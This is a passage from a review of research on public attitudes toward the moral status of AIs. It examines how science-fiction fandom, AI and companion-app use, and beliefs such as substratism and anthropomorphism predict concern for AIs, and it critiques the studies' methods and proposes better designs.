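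Spillover can also reduce concern. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested how one AI's seemingly immoral actions affect attitudes to other AIs, and concluded that people judge all AIs for them. This kind of spillover requires only that the AIs belong to the same category, not that they share a capacity to suffer. Someone who loves animals could therefore lose sympathy for AIs in general after a bad experience with a chatbot.

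A direct test of the spillover argument would randomly assign people to read about the suffering of individual animals, the value of animals as part of nature, or an unrelated topic, and then ask them all about sentient AIs. If suffering is the link, only the first text should increase concern for AIs. If both animal texts do, a general moral circle or a wish to sound kind is a more likely explanation.

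## Science fiction: exposure and fan identity

Few people have spent time with a robot, so most get their ideas about robots elsewhere. *Great Expectations*, a study of how people form expectations of social robots, points to the mass media, particularly science fiction films and series. If so, people may also get some of their moral views about machines from these stories.

Exposure is how much science fiction a person reads or watches, and fan identity is whether they consider themselves a fan. Content also matters, because viewers of *The Terminator* see a machine hunt people, while viewers of *WALL-E* hope that a robot survives. These three don't always go together. For example, a parent may watch every *Star Wars* film with their children without being a fan, and a devoted fan may read only time-travel novels with no robots in them.

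Surveys often measure exposure to science fiction loosely. Pauketat and colleagues use the AIMS question on how often people read or watch material about AI. Its examples range from movies and comics to product descriptions and journal papers, so an engineer who never reads or watches fiction could score as high as someone who often watches films about AI.

### Fan identity in the 2021 Prolific sample

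Pauketat and Anthis measured fan identity with four statements, such as "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan", which participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They based the measure on social identity theory, which holds that people draw self-esteem and a sense of belonging from the groups they identify with. The scale measures attachment to being a fan, not hours of viewing. People answered the four items very consistently (Cronbach's α = .91).

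The last column of the table shows the expected difference between someone at the top of the fan scale and someone at the bottom.

| Outcome | β | *b* per point of fan identity (95% confidence interval) | Strongest fans minus non-fans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind, future AIs (0–100) | .30 | 4.31 (2.58 to 6.03) | +26 points |
| Moral exclusion (1–7, high means less consideration) | −.36 | −0.38 (−0.50 to −0.26) | −2.3 points |
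| Moral expansiveness (0–36) | .07 | 0.22 (−0.17 to 0.61) | +1.3 points |

The first two associations are large for this subject, and both remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For moral exclusion, the coefficient for fan identity is about twice that for political views. Adding fan identity and social dominance orientation together raised the explained variance in moral exclusion by 11 percentage points, and social dominance orientation contributed almost none of that increase. All the demographic traits together had explained 13%.

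Fans did not have reliably wider moral circles. Whatever distinguishes them seems to concern machines, not kindness in general.

Some of the association with moral exclusion could come from participants' habit of agreeing with statements regardless of content, since agreement with the fairness statements counts as low exclusion. That habit can't easily explain the result for future minds, because participants rated those capacities from "not at all" to "very much" instead of agreeing or disagreeing.

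The order of the questions may matter more. Participants answered the fan items before the questions about how to treat AIs, and the survey's opening definition of artificial beings included virtual copies of human brains. Fans may have had fictional characters in mind when they reached the questions about fairness and rights. Pauketat and Anthis suggest testing whether fan identity still matters when researchers describe AIs as something ordinary, such as the next version of a home assistance device.

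### Few replications

A second sample had similar results. In the supplement to the 2023 AIMS wave, people who identified more strongly as science fiction fans were more supportive of a bill of rights for sentient AIs and more concerned about how people treat AIs. They also trusted AIs more and felt more positive emotions towards them, although trusting AIs is not the same as giving them moral consideration.

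This makes it unlikely that the result was peculiar to one small Prolific sample. It is weaker evidence of how strong the correlation is, because even a very weak correlation is statistically significant in a survey as large as AIMS. The same research group ran both surveys, so neither is a replication by independent researchers.

Later papers cite the finding more often than they test it. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a study of how people perceive minds and morality in different AIs, mentions fan identity as a factor that may affect moral judgements of AIs in particular, but it analyses familiarity with AI, a different trait. The evidence on fan identity therefore rests on two American surveys, from 2021 and 2023.

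### How many robots, or which ones?

Neither survey's fan result distinguishes fans of friendly robots from fans of hostile ones. Banks (2020), in *Optimus Primed*, came closer to measuring the content of the fiction. She asked 410 US adults to name robot characters from memory, up to three each from print, screen and interactive media, and to rate how good each character was and how much sympathy they felt for it. The screen characters people named most often included R2-D2, C-3PO, WALL-E and the Terminator. Participants then watched a video of a real humanoid robot called Ray and rated its mental capacities and how much they trusted it.

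The number of characters people recalled did not predict their judgements of Ray. This is weak evidence that exposure is irrelevant, because the published degrees of freedom (8 and 40) imply that the regression included only 49 people.

Feelings about the characters did predict judgements of Ray in an analysis of about 400 people. Those who recalled better and more sympathetic characters were more likely to think that Ray could have feelings, to trust it and to accept an invitation to work with it. Ratings of the characters and of Ray shared 7% of their variation, a correlation of about .26. Even this small figure is inflated, because the method (canonical correlation) weights the ratings to make the correlation as large as possible.

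Sympathetic characters may have made people warmer towards Ray. But someone who is warm towards robots in general would also feel sorry for WALL-E, and would give Ray high ratings whatever films they had seen.

### Choosing the stories

The same ambiguity affects fan identity. Science fiction may change attitudes, people who already find machine minds plausible may be drawn to science fiction, or another trait may lead to both the attitudes and the fandom.

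Liking technology is the obvious candidate for a third trait. Pauketat and Anthis measured it with statements such as "I relate well to technology and machines", but they added it to the regression two steps after fan identity, so the published coefficients for fan identity are not adjusted for it.

If liking technology led people both to become science fiction fans and to give AI moral consideration, and fandom had no effect of its own, a regression that included fandom and liking technology should give liking technology a clear coefficient. Its β was only −.02 for future mind and −.04 for moral exclusion. Openness to experience, which might attract people to both strange fiction and unusual moral ideas, also had coefficients near zero (.01 and .04).

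These results count against both traits, but not decisively. The later steps also included beliefs about machines, such as how much humans and AIs have in common. Liking technology could affect moral consideration through those beliefs. Openness was also poorly measured, with only two items. Since the data are public, anyone could rerun the regression with only demographics, fan identity and liking technology.

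To explain the whole association, a single third trait would have to be strongly correlated with fan identity, moral exclusion or both. If we treat β as roughly a correlation, the trait's correlations with the two would have to multiply to .36 in size, for example .6 × .6. A trait that correlated at .3 with each would account for only .09, a quarter of the association. Several weaker traits could still explain it together.

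It is harder to rule out that people choose stories to suit their views. A child who talks to the vacuum cleaner may grow up to enjoy novels about robots, and the novels may then change nothing. Researchers could investigate this by questioning the same people twice, a few years apart:

concern₂ = *a* + *b*₁ × concern₁ + *b*₂ × fandom₁

fandom₂ = *c* + *d*₁ × fandom₁ + *d*₂ × concern₁

The subscripts on "concern" and "fandom" give the round of the survey. If stories change attitudes, fans should become more concerned about AIs than non-fans who started with the same level of concern, so *b*₂ should be positive. If concern leads people to the stories, *d*₂ should be positive. Both could be true, and a third trait could still distort either coefficient, but this would be better evidence than a single round of the survey. Neither survey that measured fan identity followed people over time.

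Another way to test what explains the association is to compare fans of different kinds of science fiction. If the stories themselves cause it, it should be strongest among fans of stories about sympathetic robots and weak or reversed among fans of stories about killer machines. It should also appear among fans of time travel stories if the cause is a liking for technology.

### Experiments with stories and films

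Experiments assign the story at random, so people's own choice of fiction does not bias the results. In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, Mara and Appel (2015) had 75 people interact with Telenoid, a humanlike robot, after reading a short story, a factual leaflet about the robot, or nothing. According to OnFiction (2015), those who had read the story found Telenoid less eerie and more appealing than the others did. The difference between the story and leaflet groups suggests that the story did more than supply information.

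With about 25 people in each group, a difference between two groups had to be almost 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the experiment probably overestimates the effect. Finding a robot less creepy is also different from thinking that it can be wronged.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two science fiction films in full. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief who befriends his service robot, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about a man who claims to have built a time machine. Because both films are science fiction, the experiment tests the effect of a story about a friendly robot rather than the effect of science fiction in general.

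The robot film gave students a clearer idea of what service robots could do for elderly people. The effect was one point on a five-point scale at first and 0.97 points about 16 days later. But the film did not significantly change their willingness to use such a robot. The estimated effect was 0.16 points at first and 0.12 later, with standard errors of about 0.25, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate increase to a small decrease.

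Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect instead. The film made the idea of a service robot clearer (1.00), people with a clearer idea felt that such robots fitted their own principles better (0.38 per point), and those people were more willing to use one (0.79 per point). The indirect effect is the product of the three, 1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30 points. Only the first link comes from random assignment. The other two are correlations among the students, which could arise if students who already liked robots scored high on all three measures.

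The researchers also suggest that understanding a technology better may put some people off it, which would offset part of the indirect effect. Wanting a robot to look after one's grandmother is also different from giving the robot moral consideration.

Better evidence on moral consideration comes from shorter texts. *Mental Models of Autonomy* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 2,702 participants, who read a description of an AI as sentient, autonomous, both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient increased moral consideration more, while describing it as autonomous increased perceived threat more. This fits the idea that the content of stories matters. Films about a robot that suffers and films about one that escapes human control may shift viewers' attitudes in different directions, even though a survey would count both as science fiction.

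Brief factual information also seems to have some of the same effect as fiction. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, an experiment with 1,270 people, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) found that attitudes to robot rights became more positive after participants read about other nonhuman entities that have rights, or read corrections of common misconceptions.

People's answers after reading a description of a robot may not carry over to a real encounter. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), the way researchers presented a robot affected how much mind people saw in it when they encountered it online, but not when they met it in person. People may also keep science fiction separate from their beliefs about the world. Appel and colleagues describe research in which readers used information from a fantastic story to answer real-world questions, but less than information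 from a realistic story.

Science fiction could also broaden people's outlook more generally. PsyPost's *Science fiction may help foster a sense of global solidarity* describes studies in China that link the genre, through awe, to identification with all humanity. That solidarity need not extend to machines. If it did widen moral concern in general, American fans should have had clearly wider moral circles, but in the 2021 sample they did not.

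None of these experiments show how years of reading and watching science fiction affect people's views of AIs. The effect of a single film could grow with repetition, or most of the effect could come from the first few stories. A lifetime of science fiction also includes AIs as both victims and villains, and the effects of these portrayals may cancel out. Random assignment makes it possible to show that a story caused a change, but fans choose their stories and discuss them with other fans. If belonging to that group affects how people think about AIs, showing a film to strangers will not reproduce that effect.

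## Frequency of AI use and ownership of devices

By late 2024, 29% of Americans in Pauketat and colleagues' Ipsos sample owned an AI or robotic device, 19% worked with AI, 29% had talked with an AI, and 15% had read a book about the ethics or moral status of AI.

These kinds of contact could affect moral views in different ways. The owner of a robot vacuum may rarely think about it. Someone who works with AI all day sees it fail and engineers adjust it, which may make it seem more like a tool. Someone who tells a chatbot about a divorce may come to feel that it listens. People can also read about AI without using it, and they may find arguments for AI rights or warnings about killer robots.

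### An index that mixes use and media

Pauketat and Anthis asked participants how often they interacted with AI or robotic devices, and how often in the past year they had read or watched something about robots and AIs. Both questions used a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (daily), and the researchers averaged the answers into a "frequency of interaction" index.

In two of the three main regressions, this index had the largest coefficient of any demographic trait. Its β was .19 for the mind people attribute to future AIs and −.19 for moral exclusion, where a lower score means more consideration. Both associations remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Someone who answered "daily" to both questions would rate future minds about 17 points higher (95% confidence interval 6 to 29) than someone who answered "never", and would score about 1.3 points lower on moral exclusion (0.5 to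 2.1). People who scored higher on the index did not have reliably wider moral circles in general (β = .07), which was also true of science fiction fans.

The name of the index is misleading, because half of it has nothing to do with interaction. The two answers correlate at only .40, so some participants often read about AI but rarely used it, or the reverse. If both answers vary equally, the index's correlation with an outcome depends only on the sum of their separate correlations:

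*r*(index) = (*r*(use) + *r*(media)) ÷ √(2 × (1 + .40))

If we treat the β of .19 as a correlation, the separate correlations of use and media with the outcome must add up to about .32. This would happen if use had an effect of .23 and media had none, because people who use AI more also read about it more, so media would still correlate with the outcome at .09. It would also happen if the two effects were reversed, or if each were about .11. The published coefficient is compatible with all three cases, so it is not evidence about use alone.

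The AIMS measure of exposure to AI combines use of AI with media about it. In the 2021 wave, Pauketat and colleagues found that exposure predicted five of the six indices of moral consideration and seven of nine forecasts about a future with sentient AIs. They suggested that stories and information may shape opinion more than owning devices does, but the measure can't establish this because it also includes use.

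Another problem with the AIMS question about use is its reference to devices that "can choose their own behavior". If two people use the same chatbot every day but only one thinks it makes choices, only that person will count it. The question therefore partly measures mind perception, one of the attitudes researchers use it to predict.

The 2024 wave gives a second, approximate estimate of the association with exposure. The Prolific respondents reported more AI use and media exposure than the Ipsos respondents, so the coefficient can be estimated from how much exposure contributed to the gap between the samples, as it was for politics. The β values in the table assume that use and media exposure correlate at .40, as they did in the 2021 Prolific sample.

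| Index, AIMS 2024 | Share of gap due to exposure | Approximate β for exposure | Share of gap due to experiences with AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception | −27.6% | .19 | −4.3% |
| Moral concern for eleven kinds of AI | −9.1% | .13 | −1.6% |
| Concern for the treatment of sentient AIs | −42% | .16 | −43.8% |
| Caution about developing sentient AI | 22.4% | −.12 | −6.3% |
| Support for protecting sentient AIs, the "activism" index | −38.8% | .18 | −32.5% |
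| Perceived threat | 39.4% | −.18 | −60.0% |

The β for mind perception is about the same as in Pauketat and Anthis's study, although they asked about future AIs. People with more exposure also showed more concern for sentient AIs and more support for protecting them, but they felt less threatened and supported bans less.

The last column covers a separate measure of experiences, such as talking with an AI, reading a book about AI ethics or seeing someone abuse a robot. The Prolific respondents reported every experience more often, so a negative share means that people with more experiences scored higher. These people showed more concern for how others treat sentient AIs, but they also felt more threatened. Reading about AI ethics, for example, may make people worry both that AIs could be mistreated and that they could harm humans.

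### Devices at home and at work

In the 2021 AIMS survey, owning an AI or robotic device did not significantly predict moral consideration or forecasts about sentient AIs. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 29% of respondents owned such a device in 2023. If the share was similar in 2021, the survey could have detected a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations between owners and non-owners, so a large difference is unlikely.

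The AIMS models that Anthis and colleagues describe include both device ownership and frequency of interaction. This qualifies the result, because any effect that a device has through daily contact counts towards interaction, not ownership.

The kind of device probably matters too. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, participants rated the Roomba, a robot vacuum, lowest of all the AIs on moral patiency and Jennie, a robotic puppy, highest, though still below an ant. On a scale from 1 to 5, the moral concern of 2023 AIMS respondents averaged 2.66 for machine-like cleaning robots and 3.34 for humanlike companion robots. Answers to a yes-or-no question about ownership don't show whether someone owns a vacuum or a robotic pet.

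People may also disagree about what counts as AI. In the 2024 Ipsos sample, 70% owned a smart device, but only 29% said they owned an AI or robotic device. Presumably some owners of smart speakers counted them as AI and others didn't, which would make any real difference between owners and non-owners look smaller.

There is less evidence about working with AI. Only 4% of Pauketat and Anthis's participants (about 11 people) worked with AI in 2021, too few for a useful comparison. The 2024 Ipsos sample included about 209 people who did, enough to detect a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations.

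AI researchers work unusually closely with the technology. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between researchers and the US public in support for protecting the welfare of AIs with subjective experience. On a scale from −2 to 2, researchers averaged 0.15 and the public 0.10. Researchers were more opposed to protecting AIs without subjective experience, averaging −1.08 compared with the public's −0.58. Working closely with AI evidently doesn't prevent people from supporting protection for an AI that can feel. But researchers also differ from the public in education and nationality, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the work itself.

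### Generative AI use among the public and researchers

Dreksler and colleagues measured use more cleanly, with a question that doesn't mention reading about AI or whether the systems make choices. They asked how often people used generative AI, giving ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney as examples, on a scale from 0 (never) to 6 (more than once a day).

Among the US public, people who used AI more often were more likely to say that an AI with subjective experience should receive respect, care and legal protection from harm. They were also more supportive of protecting the welfare of such AIs for their own sake, but less likely to think that such an AI should be accountable for its actions. Four of the nine tests on protections, rights and responsibilities were significant, when we would expect fewer than one by chance.

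The accountability result makes it unlikely that frequent users just agree more with survey statements in general. They may be more willing than others to see an AI as a moral patient but less willing to see it as a moral agent. Or people who use a commercial product every day may think the company should answer for what the product does.

It is less clear that frequent users are responding to an AI's capacity to feel, because they were also more supportive of protecting AIs without subjective experience and of protecting businesses. Concern about suffering would explain neither result. Some may just have a favourable view of AI and the companies that make it.

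This explanation also fits frequent users' views on development. They were more in favour of building AIs with subjective experience and more opposed to banning them. They thought such AIs would behave more morally towards humanity than other AIs, and were less likely to consider them more dangerous. In the AIMS results, exposure was also associated with more support for protection and less support for bans.

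However, a favourable view of technology may not be enough, since liking technology hardly predicted moral consideration of AIs in Pauketat and Anthis's study. But the study adjusted that result for frequency of interaction, so it doesn't rule out a factor that influences both use and moral views.

Generative AI use predicted fewer attitudes among the AI researchers. Researchers who used it more were more supportive of protecting AIs without subjective experience and of developers trying to build AIs that have subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues do not highlight any association between use and support for protecting AIs with subjective experience, or for any of the nine protections, rights and responsibilities.

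This may be because most researchers were heavy users, and differences among people with such similar habits are hard to detect. Of the 428 researchers whose forecasts the study breaks down by use, 243 (57%) used generative AI about once a day or more. About 220 researchers answered each item on rights and responsibilities, so a standardized coefficient also had to reach about .13 to be significant.

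Researchers who used generative AI more expected AIs with subjective experience to exist sooner. The median date was 2088 among the 27 who had tried generative AI once or twice and stopped, and 2043 among the 151 who used it more than once a day. Researchers who used it more also gave more weight to an AI system's own reports when deciding whether it has subjective experience. Using the systems may have changed their minds, or researchers who expected rapid progress may have been more eager to use them. Among the public, use of generative AI did not predict forecasts of when AIs with subjective experience would exist.

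### Using AI for company

Dreksler and colleagues' question about AI use does not distinguish asking a chatbot for a recipe from asking it for comfort. If moral consideration comes from emotional attachment, these two uses should affect it differently.

*Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024), an early study, suggested that frequent use of any kind might matter. In answers collected in July 2023, people who used tools like ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute some consciousness to ChatGPT, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*.

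In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults on Prolific about their use of digital assistants such as Siri, chatbots such as ChatGPT, and "social AI" such as Replika and Character AI. Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how clearly ChatGPT has conscious experiences. The table shows how use of each kind of AI predicted that rating, with use of the other two held constant.

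| Kind of AI used | Points of consciousness per step of frequency (95% confidence interval) | Approximate β |
|---|---|---|
| Social AI | 4.50 (3.24 to 5.76) | .38 |
| Chatbots | 0.30 (−1.01 to 1.60) | .03 |
| Digital assistants | −0.02 (−1.27 to 1.24) | .00 |

The frequency scale has seven steps, so someone who used social AI more than once a day would rate ChatGPT about 32 points higher than someone who had never used social AI. Using chatbots, the category that includes ChatGPT, made no detectable difference to these ratings.

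The two studies may be compatible. People who use companion apps may also use ChatGPT more, so a study that measures only ChatGPT use could find an association that is due to companionship. The users also changed between the two studies. In July 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, frequent users were early adopters, who may have been unusually open to the idea of machine consciousness.

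Companion apps could plausibly have a stronger effect than chatbots that people use for work. The review *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* describes evidence that people see more consciousness in a language model when it uses an emotional tone, refers to its own past or admits that it might be wrong. A companion that talks about its feelings and its day gives users more of these cues than a program that corrects spreadsheets.

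Careless answers could also create an association. At least half the participants had never used social AI and most gave ChatGPT a low consciousness rating, so anyone who clicked at random would tend to score relatively high on both questions. But if one participant in twenty did this, it would produce a coefficient of only about 0.5, which could not explain most of the 4.50.

Companion users saw more consciousness in ChatGPT, but they don't seem to have a higher opinion of AI in every respect. Participants also answered questions about the populations of countries and could change their answers after seeing advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. For each step up in social AI use, they accepted conflicting advice about 2.3 percentage points less often.

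It is harder to know what companion users mean when they call a chatbot conscious. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues that the same words can express different states of mind. One user may believe that a chatbot has feelings, while another may be pretending it does to make the conversation more enjoyable. Both could choose 80 on the scale, but only the first would have a reason to think deleting the chatbot might harm it.

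Colombatto and colleagues did not ask about moral consideration, so their results don't show that companion users would support protecting AIs. Dreksler and colleagues measured support for protection but did not separate companionship from other uses. Using AI for tasks may make people more willing to protect an AI that can feel, even if it doesn't convince them that any current AI can. Alternatively, companion users may account for much of the support among frequent users in Dreksler and colleagues' survey. To test these explanations, a survey would need to ask the same people about their use of AI for tasks and for companionship, whether they think current AIs can feel, and whether they support protecting AIs that can.

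### Does use increase concern?

All of these associations could arise because people who already sympathise with machines use them more. Someone who thinks a chatbot is just a program that predicts words has little reason to confide in it. Loneliness could also lead people both to use companion apps and to see minds in machines.

In a 2018 study by Spence and others, described by Anthis and colleagues, 167 undergraduates watched a video of a human or a robot asking them to sign a petition for robot rights. Overall, 46% said they would sign, and it made no difference whether the human or the robot asked. Students with prior experience of robots were more likely to sign, as were those with positive attitudes towards robots. The researchers randomly assigned only the video, so contact with robots may have improved the students' attitudes, or students who liked robots may have sought them out.

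The sample was also small. If half the students had prior experience, only a gap of at least about 15 percentage points between the two groups in the share willing to sign would have been statistically significant.

Experiments that randomly assign people to contact with AI give better evidence about cause, but the contact is brief. Colombatto and colleagues randomised whether participants rated ChatGPT's consciousness before or after receiving advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, on 40 questions about populations. Those who rated it afterwards gave an average rating of 24.2, compared with 18.7 among those who rated it beforehand. This difference of 0.2 standard deviations was barely significant (*p* = .045), and a separate Bayesian analysis found no clear evidence for or against an effect.

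The advice also consisted of country names that the researchers had taken from the answers of earlier human participants, which is nothing like a conversation. Colombatto and colleagues cite another study, by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2023), in which people attributed greater mental capacities to ChatGPT after seeing as few as three of its answers. The size of the effect depended on how inclined people were to anthropomorphise. Neither result shows whether months of use would have a larger effect, or whether the novelty would wear off.

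Researchers can't force people to use or avoid AI for a year, but they could offer a random half of their participants a free subscription. Some of those with the offer would ignore it, and some of those without it would use AI anyway, so the difference in concern between the groups has to be scaled up:

effect of use = difference in average concern ÷ difference in share of users

Suppose the offer raises the share of weekly users from 30% to 50% and average concern by 0.05 points. The estimated effect on people who became users because of the offer is then 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25 points, assuming the offer affects concern only through use. Offering a companion app to one group and a work assistant to another would test whether the effect depends on what people use AI for.

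The spread of AI also provides a rough test of whether using it makes people more concerned about its moral status. Suppose that 30% of people use AI and average 4.5 on a concern scale, while the other 70% average 3.5, for an overall average of 3.8. If use then spreads to 80% without changing anyone's views, the overall average stays at 3.8, and the average among users falls to about 3.9 as less concerned people join them. If use causes the difference in concern, users still average 4.5, and the overall average rises to 4.3.

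So far, surveys show no lasting rise in how much mind people attribute to AI. The average mind perception score in AIMS rose by about three points between 2021 and 2023, to 48.6, but had returned to its earlier level by late 2024. The average consciousness rating for ChatGPT in Colombatto's studies fell from 25.6 in July 2023 to 21.5 a year later. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the fall reflects differences between the samples and recommend following the same people over time. News about AI could also have moved opinion in either direction, which could hide a modest effect of using AI.

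These figures also date from when many people had little direct experience of AI. In late 2024, only 29% of the Ipsos respondents said they had ever had a conversation with an AI. If unusually sympathetic people were the first to adopt AI, the association between use and concern should weaken as more reluctant people start using it at work or school. A later survey could therefore find a smaller coefficient even if the effect of use on each person had not changed.

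## Beliefs and feelings about machines

People's beliefs and feelings about machines predict their views on how machines should be treated much better than age, religion, politics or diet, each of which predicts those views only weakly. Pauketat and Anthis found that demographic traits explained 13% of the variance in moral exclusion, while the full set of predictors explained 70%.

Outlook on the future added nothing to the 13%. Social attitudes, mostly identifying as a science fiction fan, added 11 percentage points. Wider beliefs and norms added 21 points, attitudes to technology 20, and emotions towards AIs 5.

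A model can explain a high percentage of the variance by fitting chance patterns in one sample. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) used 29 individual differences to predict how much people anthropomorphised a chatbot. A stepwise model, which picks predictors by how well they perform, kept 20 and explained 75% of the variance, even after the usual adjustment for the number of predictors. A method that checks its predictions on people left out of the fitting kept six and explained about 35%. Pauketat and Anthis chose their predictors in advance, so the usual adjustment is more trustworthy in their case. It lowers the 70% to 66% and the 13% to 8%, so the gap barely changes.

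The question format doesn't explain the gap either. Participants answered questions about group hierarchy, openness to experience and liking for technology in the same sitting, on similar sliders, yet the coefficients for moral exclusion were all between −.04 and .04. The strong predictors are the ones that share a subject with the outcome, which makes them useful for predicting someone's view of AIs but less useful for explaining it.

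### Five predictors compared

Anthropomorphism is the tendency to attribute human-like mental capacities to nonhuman things. Techno-animism is the belief that technology has a spirit or life force, which need not resemble a human mind. Substratism is prejudice against beings that are not made of biological material, analogous to speciesism.

For human–AI overlap, participants chose one of seven pairs of circles, from separate to almost merged, to show how connected they thought humans were to robots and AIs. Positive emotion is the average of how much respect, admiration, compassion, awe and excitement they felt towards AIs.

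| Predictor | Sample item | β, moral exclusion | β, future mind | β, moral expansiveness | Variance in exclusion added by this predictor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substratism | "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans" | .48 | −.30 | −.18 | 14.5% |
| Techno-animism | "The boundaries between humanity, nature, and technology are vague and interchangeable" | −.38 | .28 | .02 | 8.9% |
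| Positive emotion | How much respect do you feel towards robots/AI? (paraphrased) | −.29 | .19 | .08 | 4.6% |
| Human–AI overlap | Seven pairs of circles | −.15 | .18 | .00 | 1.5% |
| Anthropomorphism | "To what extent does the average robot have consciousness?" | −.07 | .08 | .07 | 0.3% |

In the third column, negative values mean more moral consideration. After correction for multiple tests, every predictor except anthropomorphism was significantly associated with both moral exclusion and future mind. None was significantly associated with moral expansiveness, though substratism came closest (corrected *p* = .145).

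The last column comes from the published *t*-statistics:

added variance = *t*² × (1 − *R*²) ÷ residual degrees of freedom

For substratism, this is 10.10² × (1 − .64) ÷ 253 ≈ .145, or 14.5 percentage points. Substratism alone therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the 20 points that attitudes to technology added.

Unpleasant feelings were a much weaker predictor than pleasant ones. Pauketat and Anthis expected people who felt disgust, anger or fear towards AIs to exclude them more from moral consideration, but the coefficient for negative emotion was only −.05. The coefficients for perceived threats to jobs and safety (.06) and to human identity (.01) were also close to zero, although the identity scale was too unreliable to rule out a larger association.

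### Why anthropomorphism did so poorly

Researchers have long treated anthropomorphism as central to how people respond to robots, so its small coefficients are surprising. They are small partly because the scale also included items about animals, such as how far a cheetah experiences emotions, and someone who thinks cheetahs have feelings may not think robots do.

The regression also included anthropomorphism and techno-animism in the same step, so the coefficient for anthropomorphism comes from comparing people who are equally animist. If people who see consciousness in robots also tend to see spirit in them, neither coefficient reflects what the two beliefs explain in common, and anthropomorphism has less left to explain.

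It did predict how much mind people attributed to the AIs of 2021 and how much they valued those AIs' feelings. The first result is nearly circular, because asking about the average robot's consciousness is already asking about the minds of current AIs.

The AIMS survey of 2021 used four anthropomorphism items, all about technology. Pauketat and colleagues report that people showed more moral consideration if they scored higher on anthropomorphism or techno-animism, and less if they scored higher on substratism. The two animism items, one of which was "Artificial beings contain a spirit", were more literal than the one in the table. Anthropomorphism was again a weaker and less consistent predictor than techno-animism, so the cheetah item can't fully explain the earlier result. The report's text doesn't give the sizes of these associations.

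Human-likeness may still matter, because the scales measure a trait of the person, while much of the earlier research varied how humanlike the machine was. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), for instance, studied about 200 people's reactions to the abuse of three types of robot that differed in how human they seemed. It links anthropomorphism to whether people care about the abuse, and their broader moral values to how they reason about it. A humanlike robot could arouse concern in nearly everyone, including people who score low on an anthropomorphism questionnaire.

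### Is substratism just moral exclusion under another name?

The substratism item in the table nearly restates moral exclusion. If the two scales measure the same attitude, substratism doesn't explain moral exclusion.

Even so, counting for less doesn't logically rule out being owed fairness. Many people think that a dog counts for less than a child and that beating the dog is still wrong. Nor does a habit of agreeing with everything produce the association. Agreement raises a person's score on most of the substratism items but lowers it on moral exclusion, so the habit would weaken the positive coefficient for substratism. (It would strengthen the negative one for techno-animism, where agreement counts as more animism.)

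The AIMS version is harder to defend because its other item is "Humans have the right to use artificial beings however they want to". Anyone who agrees with that item has more or less denied that people can wrong an AI.

Neither AIMS item mentions what the beings are made of. Someone may agree with both because they think machines feel nothing, and might care just as little about an unfeeling computer grown from living cells. They would score high on substratism without being prejudiced against silicon.

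In the scale's defence, Pauketat and Anthis found that it predicted support for pro-rights policies, willingness to protest and the mind people attribute to future AIs, as well as moral exclusion. The policy items are worded differently, and one of them opposes cruel punishment of autonomous AIs.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a second measure of moral exclusion would pass the same test. Suppose that the substratism scale were nothing but an imperfect copy of the exclusion scale, correlating with it at .80. Its correlation with any other outcome would then be .80 times that of moral exclusion:

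policy support: .80 × −.81 ≈ −.65

future mind: .80 × −.58 ≈ −.46

moral expansiveness: .80 × −.26 ≈ −.21

A mere copy would therefore predict policy support well, future mind moderately and moral expansiveness weakly. The published coefficients for future mind (−.30) and moral expansiveness (−.18) follow the same order, but they are adjusted for other predictors, so they are not directly comparable with these figures. Predicting policy support well is not evidence against circularity, because a circular measure would do so too.

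The future mind measure is the best evidence for the substratism scale. The strongest substratists gave ratings about 29 points lower out of 100 than the weakest. Wording alone can't explain this association, because the measure's items contain no moral language and don't ask whether people agree with a statement. But the association could arise because people who doubt that machines will feel conclude that machines count for less, in which case the supposed prejudice follows from a belief about minds.

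Pauketat and Anthis used substratism as a predictor, while Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023) treated it as an outcome in their experiment on imagining an artificial entity's perspective. Compared with trying to stay objective, imagining that perspective had a marginal indirect effect on substratism through the sense of overlap. According to their supplemental materials, the effect was no longer significant once they added further control variables.

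Newer work focuses on what robots are made of. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) reports six experiments in which people treated robots differently from humans even when the two were indistinguishable. Participants saw the robots as lacking consciousness and a soul because they were not biological. The difference in treatment persisted when the robots did purely mechanical work and when the researchers reminded participants of the robots' useful abilities, such as superior memory.

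These experiments give better evidence that material matters to people, but whether to call this "speciesism" is debatable. The belief that only living tissue can be conscious is a claim about how the world works. The closest parallel to speciesism would be accepting that a silicon robot suffers exactly as a human does and still giving its suffering less weight.

In *Substratism* (2026), Ladak, Wilks and colleagues developed and validated a new scale in five preregistered studies with 2,129 participants. In the first study, a single underlying factor fitted the answers best. This supports treating substratism as one attitude, but it does not show that the scale measures something different from moral exclusion.

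A direct test would randomly assign participants to read about one of two AIs with the same feelings and behaviour, one built from silicon and the other from lab-grown neurons. If the scale measures what its name implies, high scorers should show much less concern for the silicon AI than for the biological one, while low scorers should treat both alike. If high scorers show equally little concern for both, the scale measures a low opinion of artificial beings in general.

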